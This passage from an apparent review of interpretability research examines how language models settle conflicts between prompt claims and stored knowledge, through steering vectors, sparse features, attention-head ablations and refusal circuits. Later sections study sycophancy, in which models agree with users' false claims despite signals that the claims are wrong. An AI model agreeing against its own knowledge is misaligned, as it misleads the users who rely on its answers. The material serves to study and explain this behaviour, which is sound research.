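A head that acts as a memory head or a context head in one prompt format may not play that role in another, as L9H3 and L13H5 in Gemma show. The size of the effect from pruning such heads and the share of answers a model gives from memory also depend on the prompt format. The evidence for a shared set of copying heads covers many relations, but mostly in short, repetitive templates. JuICE shows that a few heads can steer answers in the same direction across several formats if they are selected for doing so.

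## Choosing between the prompt and memory

Attention heads that copy, recall and suppress could settle a conflict without any part of the model representing which source to follow. The model would answer London or Warsaw depending on which had the higher logit. But a model might also compute a separate signal, meaning roughly "use the prompt" or "use memory", that later layers use to produce an answer. Such a signal would be useful for controlling models. Scaling a single head can change answers about capitals, but Fouilhé and colleagues point out that it may not steer a model reliably, because heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

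### Telling a model which source to use

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) looked for this signal by writing the choice into the prompt. A typical prompt states that the capital of France is London, adds either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", and then asks for the capital of France. The two versions differ only in the instruction. This avoids a problem with the plain conflict prompt, where removing the contradiction also changes the city that the model could copy.

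The team used 2,048 examples to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to follow these instructions. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model answered London under one instruction and Paris under the other. The tuned models got 85 to 95% of pairs right.

To do this, a model has to recall one answer, find the other in the prompt and choose between them. The team traced each step with a different pair of prompts, patching only the attention outputs at the last token. The table gives the results for Llama.

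| What the patch traces | What differs between the two prompts | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context" | 12–16 |
| The memory answer | The country in the question | 13–18 and 24 |
| The context answer | The city in the false claim | 24–28 |

Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the model's choice in both directions. When the patch made the model switch to the context answer, that answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues therefore concluded that the earlier layers carry the instruction, not the answer itself, and that later layers act on it. Layer 24 mattered for both answers. The researchers suggest that it fetches whichever one the instruction calls for, but they did not test this directly.

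### One direction in one layer

They then asked whether a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 represents the choice. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1. The value of a residual-stream vector $h$ along this direction is $u^{\top}h$, and one can replace that value with the value from another prompt while leaving everything perpendicular to $u$ unchanged:

$$h'_t = h_t + (u^{\top}h_s - u^{\top}h_t)\,u$$

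Here $h_t$ comes from the prompt that receives the new value, and $h_s$ comes from the prompt that supplies it. The team froze the model and adjusted $u$ until the replacement made the model answer as if it had received the other instruction.

Next they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand to 6 for the context and −6 for memory. The tuned Llama model got 83% of pairs right this way, compared with 95% with the instruction in the prompt. The same direction worked in models without this fine-tuning. The ordinary instruct version of Llama reached 73% without any examples, well above its score with written instructions. The base model did better than the tuned model when the prompt included ten examples, but scored 0% without them. Gemma and Mistral each had its own comparable direction.

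Some evidence also suggests that models set this value themselves. Versions of Llama with a larger gap between their values under the two instructions tended to be more accurate on the task, with a correlation of 0.908.

These prompts contain an explicit instruction, but the Poland prompt doesn't. The steering results show that the direction can control the answer to a plain conflict prompt, but not that a model uses the direction to choose between sources when it hasn't been told which to follow. Steering also worked better when the model could copy its answer from the prompt than when it had to reason from a false premise, as in an arithmetic problem that redefines a number.

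### Steering with sparse features

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used many directions instead of one. They took them from a sparse autoencoder, which converts a residual-stream vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, mostly zeros, and then approximately rebuilds $h$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(h-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

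The autoencoder learns $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions $f_i$ from the model's activations, and $\sigma$ keeps every $z_i$ nonnegative. Each direction $f_i$ is a sparse feature, and $z_i$ measures how active it is. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, so that changing it affects little else.

Their method, SpARE, selects and edits features as follows:

1. Run the model on conflict prompts and separate the cases in which it gave the context answer from those in which it gave the memory answer.
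2. For each feature, calculate how much its activity at the last token reveals about which answer the model gave (their mutual information), and keep the most informative features.
3. Label a feature "context" or "memory" according to which group of cases has the higher average activity.
4. To steer towards memory, reduce the context features and raise the memory features.

For a feature $i$, let $c_i$ be its average activity in the context cases if it is a context feature, and zero otherwise. Let $m_i$ be the equivalent for memory. The edited vector is

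$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i \big(\max(m_i - z_i,\, 0) - \min(z_i,\, c_i)\big)\, f_i$$

The minimum keeps the edit from subtracting more of a feature than is present, and the maximum keeps it from adding to a feature that is already active enough. These limits matter because the method had almost no effect when the team made the same edit on every prompt.

Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which a wrong name replaces the right one. Steering Llama 3 8B towards memory raised memory answers from 26.6% to 47.5%, and steering it towards the prompt raised prompt answers from 42.7% to 77.7%. Every method they compared was less effective at steering towards memory than towards the prompt. When they removed the features of one behaviour without adding those of the other, the model gave neither answer. They take this as evidence that the edit removes the original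 behaviour, but an edit that simply damaged the model could have the same result.

The features that best predict a choice are not always the best ones for changing it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, selected features in the same way and then steered with each one separately. Most had little effect, but a few in Gemma 2 9B worked better alone than the whole set did together. In one layer, the most useful feature ranked below many that had little effect.

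Zhang and colleagues suspect that many weak features are active only because a strong one activates them. Such a weak feature would be highly informative about the answer but contribute little to it. They therefore raised one feature at a time, recorded which others became more active, and kept the features that many others activated. For Gemma, they kept eight. On average, accuracy was 18% better than with the best method that steers many features at once. They steered only towards the prompt, and mainly tested cases in which the model had originally ignored it. Side effects were relatively small in a separate check on cases without a conflict.

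### Relevant and irrelevant contexts

The steering vector of Farahani and colleagues requires neither fine-tuning nor an autoencoder. They built it from 7,642 examples covering 27 relations. For the Poland question, a relevant context would state that London is Poland's capital, and an irrelevant one might mention London in a sentence about gardening. At a chosen layer and token, the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, and steering adds a multiple of it:

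$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ favours recall by making the activations more like those for an irrelevant context. Restoring recall required a multiplier of 30 and worked only at the false answer, while a multiplier of −3 was enough to induce copying.

The paper's title says that copying is easier to induce than recall. Copying did take a smaller push, but inducing it worked less often. When the question came before the context, Gemma 2 2B recovered the memory answer on up to 66% of questions from PopQA, whereas induced copying peaked at 34%. On a second set, EntityQuestions, copying peaked at 38%, while the paper gives the figure for recall as 42% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. When the context came first, induced copying peaked at 3% on both sets, while recall reached 54% on PopQA and 43% on EntityQuestions.

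The two tests also used different prompts. The recall test used a confident false statement about the subject, while the copying test used a vague sentence such as "Official logs include the London entry." The instructions told the model to copy an answer from the context if there was one, so restoring recall meant overriding them. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have affected what they measured.

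Adding the recall vector at the false answer reduced the model's attention to that answer and increased its attention to the subject. The vector may therefore restore recall by making "London" harder for later heads to read, without changing any general preference for memory. That would explain why it works only at the false answer.

### Comparing a question with and without a passage

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) claims broader control with a newer method. The method averages a model's activations at the last token of questions asked alone, then does the same for those questions placed after false passages. It subtracts the second average from the first in the layer where the two point in the most different directions. Adding the result to Gemma 2 9B's activations raised the share of answers from memory on NQ-Swap from 32.8% to 80.9%.

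The direction also worked on some other kinds of prompt. Lou and colleagues learned it from NQ-Swap, then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on Li, Chen and Tong's dataset of substitution and coherent conflicts. It raised memory answers there from 15.8% to 83.9%, but on CounterFact only from 35.7% to 38.9%. Steering the other way improved Llama's score from 62% to 82% on a test with deliberately false documents. It improved the score only from 33.6% to 35.0% on a test of following instructions about format and length, which involves no conflict between the prompt and memory.

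A control experiment suggests that much of the effect comes from the presence of any passage, rather than from conflict. Lou and colleagues built two more directions, one from passages that supported the right answer and one from irrelevant passages. On the dataset of substitution and coherent conflicts, these raised the share of answers Llama gave from memory from 15.9% to 72.6% and 74.0%, compared with 86.5% for the direction built from false passages. The directions were also very similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.88 to 0.90.

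Steering towards memory also lowered accuracy when the prompt contained no false passage. On questions that Llama had always answered correctly, accuracy fell to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset. A direction that only made the model use its memory should not have had this effect. Lou and colleagues describe the direction as a useful control axis and not a complete mechanism.

### Decoding, steering and relying on a signal

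All these methods change a model's answers from outside, which doesn't establish that the unedited model uses the same directions. The table shows how the evidence for each claim can mislead.

| Claim | Test | Why a positive result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the signal | Train a probe to decode it | Later layers may not use what the probe reads |
| The signal can change the answer | Add a vector, or set a value by hand | The edit may create a state that never occurs in normal use |
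| The model relies on the signal | Exchange values that occur in normal runs and check whether the behaviour follows | The direction may carry other information, or the exchange may activate an unused route |

Dahiya and Blondin give an example of a signal that can be decoded but does not explain the model's behaviour. In their smallest Pythia model, early in training when it preferred the repeated name, John, they found a direction that encodes whether a name has already appeared. The direction seemed a plausible cause of this preference, but removing it lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. Accuracy should have risen if the direction had made the model prefer John, so the direction affected the answer without causing that preference.

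Exchanging natural values can mislead too, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for one prompt and −1 for another, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 for both prompts. Neither number normally explains why the model answers the two prompts differently. Now exchange the value along a diagonal direction that combines them:

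$$u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1), \qquad h_s = (1,0), \qquad h_t = (-1,0)$$

The formula for the exchange gives

$$h'_t = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\,u = (0,1)$$

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, and the answer may change with it. The experiment has activated a route that was inactive in both normal runs, even though it appears to have found the signal the model uses.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 Small, in an MLP layer that contributes little to choosing between Mary and John. They also showed that changing a fact by editing MLP weights can work through a dormant route, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing did not find them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion also rules out good explanations, and they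 attribute the practical examples to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions.

The objection could apply to Minder and colleagues' direction, because they trained it to change the answer. But they worked in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. The problem is also less likely for a direction calculated as the difference between the averages for two groups of prompts, because a dormant number has the same value in both groups and so adds nothing to the difference.

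### Exchanging the authority of a claim

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) used such a difference to test whether the unedited model relies on a signal of this kind. They asked models the colour of grass after telling them either "The grass is definitely purple" or "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." The claim is equally false in both, but the first states it with more authority. They compared the logits of 12 colours and counted how often the model favoured the colour in the prompt.

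They calculated the direction from prompts in which the claim was true, such as one stating that grass is definitely green. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for low-authority prompts, $\mu_L$, from the average for high-authority ones, $\mu_H$, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$s = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_L}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_L \rVert}$$

Since context and memory agree in these prompts, the direction cannot simply encode which of two conflicting answers the model gave.

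Steering confirmed that the direction can control the choice. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times the original difference to low-authority prompts raised the share of context answers from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference from high-authority prompts lowered it from 90% to 6%. Directions built from cited evidence, the credibility of the source or a consensus also worked on one another's prompts, so the effect was not tied to the words "definitely" and "rumor". In Qwen, the phrases "I am certain" and "I might be wrong" barely changed the model's unsteered answers, and the direction built from them had little effect.

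The test of natural use then replaced these large pushes with values from the model's own runs. For each matched pair of prompts, the team exchanged values as in Minder and colleagues' method, but along $s$. The low-authority prompt received the high-authority prompt's value and kept the rest of its activation, and the team also did the reverse. Because an exchange in one layer had a smaller effect, they repeated it in eight layers, letting the model recompute the layers in between.

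### How much of the gap the exchange closes

Let $p_H$ and $p_L$ be the normal shares of context answers for high- and low-authority prompts. Let $p_{L \leftarrow H}$ be the share for low-authority prompts after they receive high-authority values, and $p_{H \leftarrow L}$ the share after the reverse exchange. The measure is

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

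The two effects are added together, so a signal that fully explained the gap would score 200%, not 100%. Suppose the normal shares are 90% and 14%, a gap of 76 points. If one exchange raised the lower share to 40% and the other reduced the higher share to 64%, each would change the share by 26 points, about a third of the gap, but the score would be 52/76, or 68%.

The actual score was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, so an exchange in one direction covered on average about 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap. The abstract says the exchange reproduces 30 to 68% of the shift, which makes the effect sound twice as large as it was.

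The evidence is also much stronger for Qwen than for the other two models. Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect in any of them, but a random direction may miss the parts of the activation that vary most. A stricter control used random directions weighted towards those parts and perpendicular to $s$. The authority direction had seven times the effect of the strongest such control in Qwen, but only 1.2 times in Llama, and in OLMo its effect was barely larger than the control's.

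The experiment supports the idea that, at least in Qwen, natural variation along this direction affects the choice between the prompt and memory. Most of the gap remains unexplained, and the experiment tested only how a claim's presentation affects that choice.

### Borrowing a direction from another task

Shih and colleagues tested whether Qwen uses the same direction for other facts with a second task about what objects are made of, which had 12 possible materials as answers. Exchanging values along directions learned from materials closed 57.4% of the gap on this task. Directions learned from colours closed only 8.5%, even though the exchanged values came from the material prompts. The best control closed 4.3%. On the colour task, material directions closed 21.4% of the gap, compared with 73.6% for colour directions.

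Values transferred better than directions. Keeping the material directions but inserting values measured on colour prompts closed 68.4% of the gap. This fell to 7.7% when the team broke the link between the values and high or low authority.

This result is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it may seem. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so the colour prompts may have supplied little more than a high or low number. The material directions determined the effect of that number. A model with a separate authority signal for each kind of question could produce the same result if the signals' values happened to fall in similar ranges.

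Minder and colleagues suggested that one fundamental subspace controls whether a model uses context or memory. The weak transfer between colours and materials is evidence against a single authority direction for every task, but it does not directly contradict their result. Their direction represents an instruction about which source to use, while Shih and colleagues' direction represents how trustworthy a claim sounds. A model could compute authority differently for each task and then pass the result to a shared signal.

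### Adding more dimensions

If one direction explains only part of the gap, the rest of the signal might lie in others. Shih and colleagues tested this in Qwen by exchanging values along up to four directions at each layer. They took the extra ones from the differences between high- and low-authority prompts that contained a false claim, and tested them on 24 subjects that they had not used to find the directions. The average effect of an exchange, as a share of the gap, was:

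| Directions exchanged | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 75.5% |
| 4 | 83.6% |

This apparently strong evidence for a signal with several dimensions failed the controls. The team shuffled the labels "high" and "low" 99 times and constructed a new set of directions each time. With two directions, all 99 shuffled sets did at least as well as the real one, and with four, 66 did. Random mixtures of the extra directions also did better than the chosen second direction.

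The extra directions influence the answer on new subjects, but there is no evidence that they represent authority. Each one copies more of one prompt's activation into the other, possibly including information about the answer. Without the shuffled labels, the rise from 32.6% to 83.6% would have looked like a nearly complete explanation of how authority affects the choice.

### A readable signal with little effect

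In a final test, Shih and colleagues used facts about states and countries. A direction learned from one set separated high from low authority in the other with a score of at least 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But swapping values along that direction in any single layer changed the share of context answers by at most 1.4 points when transferring one way and 3.8 points the other way, compared with natural gaps of 45 and 49 points.

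Adding redundant statements that left the facts and possible answers unchanged reduced the natural gaps to 12 and 6.5 points, but authority remained just as easy to decode. Irrelevant padding reduced the gaps similarly. The activations can therefore clearly encode a claim's authority even when authority has little influence on the answer.

The small effect of the exchange is weaker evidence that the model ignores the direction. For colours, Shih and colleagues exchanged values in eight layers because exchanging them in one had less effect, but they did not do this for states and countries. There, they also used a direction borrowed from the other set of facts, and borrowed directions had worked poorly between colours and materials even across eight layers.

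## Recognising and rejecting a false claim

If a model reads "The capital of Poland is London" and does not repeat it, we cannot tell why from the output alone. "Warsaw" may simply have had a higher logit than "London". The model may have given the claim less weight because of its source, regardless of its content. It may have represented the claim as false. Or it may have declined to answer for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true.

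| What happened inside the model | What would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The memory answer scored higher | Components' contributions to both logits, and a changed answer when those contributions change | Mechanism traced in part, mostly in small models and repetitive prompts |
| The model discounted the source | A changed answer when only the source changes, and an internal signal that carries this effect from one run to another | Causal evidence for a signal, but no traced circuit |
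| The model represented the claim as false | A signal that separates true from false claims in matched wording, and acceptance of the claim when only that signal changes | Mostly correlational; some interventions change agreement, but no traced path leads from memory to rejection |
| The model declined to answer | Components that trigger or block a refusal, and a changed response when researchers alter them | Mechanism traced in part for unfamiliar names, but not for false claims |

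### False examples and the heads that copy them

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models false examples to imitate. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled texts, such as sentences marked positive or negative, followed by a new text to classify. The labels were either all correct or consistently swapped, so that every positive sentence was marked negative. With 40 examples, swapping the labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 percentage points. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the examples taught, which shows that it was imitating them rather than guessing.

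The logit lens showed similar accuracy in the early layers whether the examples were correct or false. In GPT-J, accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the 14 datasets, then kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads from those layers worked almost as well (47.6%), while removing only the MLPs hardly helped (38.0%). The gain from removing late layers was much smaller in GPT-2 XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points).

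The team then looked for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same category as the new text. Given "beet", such a head might attend to the label "sport" that the prompt had attached to "tomato" and "garlic". An ordinary induction head needs a repeated token, but these heads match by category. Their score is

$$PM(h) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same}} A_i \;-\; \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other}} A_i$$

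where $A_i$ is the head's attention from the new text to the label of example $i$, "same" and "other" refer to the example's category, and $k$ is the number of possible labels. Halawi and colleagues picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J using a toy dataset and set their outputs to zero. This narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, with little loss when the examples were correct. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's.

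Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. Their results support only the weaker conclusion that the middle layers favour the right label more often than the last layer does. The middle layers may not have used the false labels yet, rather than having rejected them. When the team replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one sentiment dataset, stopping early no longer gave better accuracy than chance, so the early advantage seems to come from what the model has learned about the label words. Stopping at the layer where results with correct and false examples diverge also improved accuracy on most datasets when the examples were correct, so some of the benefit does not depend on the labels being false.

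### Contradictory facts learned in training

Two answers can also compete when neither is in the prompt. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts by training four models further on short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of them had a second biography that changed either their university or their employer. The team also trained a clean copy of each model without the second biographies.

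They then had each model complete sentences about the disputed details. In GPT-2 XL, logit-lens readings from both copies became steadily more certain until layer 40 of 48. After that, the clean copy's readings became still more certain, while the other copy's became less certain. The other three models showed the same pattern.

To change the answer, the team used JuICE, a two-run method, to amplify the 30 heads that contributed most to the alternative answer. The models switched in 84 to 99% of cases, but in only 48 to 78% when the team created contradictions about real subjects from DynamicQA. The team suggests that both of these answers already occur in many places in the original training data, so fewer heads favour only one.

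If a model had one circuit for handling contradictions, the same attention heads should matter for most people and facts. Pham and colleagues therefore patched only the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half the cases. Patching them changed 5 to 52% of answers about fictional people, depending on the model, and 3 to 29% of answers about real subjects. They concluded that separate circuits probably retrieve the two facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer. They call this evidence inconclusive, partly because they intervened only on attention. Ranking heads by how much they favour one answer could also miss a head that compares the two answers without favouring either.

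### Knowledge that a false statement overrides

A false sentence in the prompt can prevent a model from using a fact it would otherwise recall. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Culture Within* with 9,261 scenarios about social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the reference work behind the dataset, the host should open it later, but the prompt could include the false claim that people there open gifts immediately. Such claims reduced the share of answers matching the documented norm from 58.2% to 17.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 63.2% to 16.2% in Gemma-3-12B and from 74.5% to 42.9% in Qwen-3.5-27B.

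The team used attention knockout to test whether the models still had access to the right answer. They stopped every position after the user's message from attending to the false norm. Correct answers rose from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma, almost equalling the rates for prompts that never stated the norm. Most of the effect came from a few middle layers, 12 to 15 in Llama and 18 to 23 in Gemma. In Llama, blocking eight heads was nearly as effective as blocking all 128 in those layers.

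Qwen's architecture did not allow this kind of knockout. In all three models, the team also erased the norm by replacing the vectors at its tokens with an average taken from the description of the situation. The table separates scenarios by whether the model had answered them correctly when the prompt gave only the country.

| Answers that matched the documented norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
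| Previously correct, false norm present | 25.5% | 17.6% | 53.3% |
| Previously correct, false norm erased | 84.7% | 86.0% | 93.4% |
| Previously incorrect, false norm present | 7.3% | 7.0% | 27.1% |
| Previously incorrect, false norm erased | 27.3% | 30.5% | 22.9% |

Erasing the norm mainly restored answers that the model could already give. The false norm had therefore overridden the model's knowledge without removing it. But because erasing or blocking the norm makes the run resemble one in which the prompt never contained it, the experiment does not show that the right answer was active inside the model while it followed the false norm.

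The models also read true and false norms at the same depth, which suggests that this route does little to check whether the information it carries is true. Qwen gave the documented answer 48% of the time when the prompt simply stated the false norm, 5% when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, and 91% when the user expressed doubt about it. The norm was equally false each time, so the difference must come from how the prompt presented it. Like the exchange of authority signals in Qwen2.5-7B, this is causal evidence that presentation affects how far a model follows a claim. Neither experiment identified the components that make a model give a claim less weight when the prompt uses a word such as "rumor".

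### Reporting a belief without adopting it

Suppose a prompt says that James believes London is the capital of Poland. A model should answer "London" if asked what James believes and "Warsaw" if asked for the actual capital. It therefore has to use the false claim for one question and disregard it for the other.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this problem that a system of AI agents designed and ran. In Pythia-1B, the agents found separate heads for answering questions about the attributed belief and about the fact. Setting the output of L4H1 to zero lowered accuracy on the attributed belief from 86% to 34% and left accuracy on the fact at 71%. Setting the outputs of three other heads (L7H5, L9H1 and L12H1) to zero lowered accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the attributed belief to 100%. Neither change greatly harmed the model's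 predictions of ordinary text. The agents found similar heads in OLMo.

The paper calls the three heads "personal belief" heads, because the model needs them to give its own answer when someone else's differs. A simpler possible explanation for the rise to 100% is that, without these heads, the model just repeats the stated claim whatever the question. Removing heads that strengthen recall, or that suppress copying in general, would produce the same result. Testing the model with James holding a true belief would help separate these explanations, as Campregher and colleagues' true prompts did for the negative heads.

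The order in which the abilities developed also fits the simpler explanation. Pythia-1B could report attributed beliefs well by training step 2,000 of 143,000, but it learned more gradually to keep to the facts. Reporting what James believes may require little more than copying, and copying also appeared before suppression in Dahiya and Blondin's experiments on Pythia models.

The agents then used a probe to classify each question and amplified the matching heads. This raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. The heads therefore help control which answer the model gives, but the experiments do not show that any of them represents James's belief as false.

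### Signals that a claim is false

Linear probes can separate true from false statements using a model's activations. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, cites several such results, including one by Marks and Tegmark (2024). But the model may not use this information to reject false statements.

Arif and colleagues tested whether models' activations distinguish true norms from false ones, and how well that signal predicts behaviour. They compared activations under true and false norms for the same country and isolated the part of the difference that appeared only when the prompt named the country. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this signal separated true from false norms with scores of 0.69 in Llama, 0.67 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. It was worse at predicting whether the model would resist a false norm, scoring 0.575 in Llama and Gemma and 0.731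 in Qwen.

Training the models on answers that corrected false norms raised the separation scores to between 0.94 and 0.98. On countries absent from this training, the models gave the documented answer despite the false norm in 86 to 93% of cases. Their answers also depended less on the stated norm, whether true or false, and agreement with true norms fell by 5 to 7 points. Since the signal and the weight given to the prompt changed together, the improvement may not come from the signal. Models trained only on correct answers about each country, with no stated norms, followed false norms more often than before.

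Pandey studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output changed between right and wrong user opinions, and again by how much it changed between true and false statements that no user had endorsed. The two rankings shared between 40 and 87% of their top heads. Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

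Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. The ablation shows that the heads help Gemma resist a false claim, but it did not reduce Gemma's accuracy at judging whether statements are true. Other components must therefore be able to make that judgement, and the experiment does not show how their result reaches the heads. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was at chance (50%) before and after the ablation, so this test provides little evidence about what the heads do in that model.

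In 70-billion-parameter models, ablating the shared heads no longer showed that they were necessary. Removing the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones still raised agreement in Llama-3.3-70B by 27 percentage points. Without this intervention, the model agreed with false claims 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same base weights but different post-training. The share of top heads common to both rankings was nearly the same in the two models. Post-training can apparently make a model agree with false claims less often without giving it a new way to detect errors.

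In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that the direction associated with sycophancy overlaps only slightly with directions that earlier researchers had linked to truthful answers. Pandey replies that the same heads can write different directions for different tasks. When users stated opinions on contested questions with no factual answer, many of the same heads were involved, but they wrote a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

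*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* offers an explanation in which the model need not detect an error. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion begins to affect the last position around layer 12, but the model retrieves an answer only after layer 16. When the opinion is false, the logit lens then shows the wrong answer gaining a lead. The right answer does not lead at any earlier stage, whereas it did in GPT-J with false examples. Probes could recover the user's answer from the heads that carry the opinion, but not the correct answer with much accuracy. Ablating a small set of these heads removed most of the agreement and left accuracy on ordinary questions almost unchanged. The opinion may therefore influence retrieval before the model has recalled anything that contradicts it.

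The two accounts are compatible if they concern different heads. The paper argues that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness, because Pandey found them by contrasting right and wrong opinions. Some heads could then bring in the user's answer while others counteract it when it is wrong.

A user can also make a model abandon a correct answer without proposing a different one. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Probes could read the original correct answer from several of the others, and the paper concludes that these heads suppress it. Patching shows that they contribute to the change of answer, but the evidence for suppression comes from the probes, not from a measured fall in the answer's logit. Whatever mechanism rejects the answer here, it responds to the user's doubt even though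 the answer is true.

### Declining to answer

The clearest mechanism for withholding an answer responds to unfamiliar names. Researchers traced it in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. These make an opening such as "I apologize" more likely.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves them active. Asked which sport Batkin plays, the model says that it cannot find a record of such a person.
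3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

Interventions support this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport. Inhibiting them on the question about Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

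The same mechanism can produce invented answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weakly activate the "known answer" features, which switched off the default refusal. The model could not recall a suitable paper, so it produced a plausible guess. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made it decline to answer.

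Experiments with sparse autoencoders also made another chat model invent answers about unknown entities and refuse to answer questions about known ones. In that model, the direction for an unknown entity reduced attention in the heads that extract a subject's attributes, so unfamiliarity can weaken recall as well as encourage refusal.

None of this gives the model a way to reject London as Poland's capital. Poland is familiar, so the "known entity" features should make an answer more likely, whether right or wrong. The "can't answer" features become active both when the assistant lacks information and when it questions a premise, so their activity alone would not show that the model had found a claim to be false.

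Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that models' representations of different reasons for declining to answer partly overlap. They built pairs of questions that differed only in the phrase that should prevent an answer. For missing knowledge, they asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. Other pairs matched a clear question with an ambiguous one, or a harmless request with a harmful one. For each reason, they averaged the difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair to get one direction.

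Adding any of these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made it decline more often, and subtracting them made it decline less. Random directions had no such effect. The direction for one reason also changed how often the model declined for the other reasons. The fact that a steering vector makes a model refuse to answer is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents falsehood.

Ordinary questions often contain false assumptions about familiar things. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 500 questions with false premises and 500 with sound ones, from the same Reddit forum. Measures of the models' confidence in their answers hardly separated the two groups, scoring 0.50 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave scores of 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth. On average, Qwen2.5-7B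 rated the soundness of the premise at 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for those with false premises.

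## Why research has concentrated on recall

In 2024 Ortu and colleagues wrote that most interpretability research analysed single mechanisms, such as copying or factual recall. They cited examples but did not count papers. Surveys of the field provide a rough check on that claim, because writing a survey requires deciding how much space to give each topic.

### What recent surveys cover

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, the April 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues, has a section on managing a model's knowledge. The section first describes nine papers on ways to change what a model knows. A later paragraph describes four papers on conflicts between memory and the prompt, including those by Jin and colleagues and by Li, Chen and Tong. "Suppression" in that paragraph's heading refers to researchers suppressing attention heads, not to heads that lower the odds of an answer. At least one other paper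 among the 41 in the survey's list on knowledge, the sparse-feature study by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, is also about conflict.

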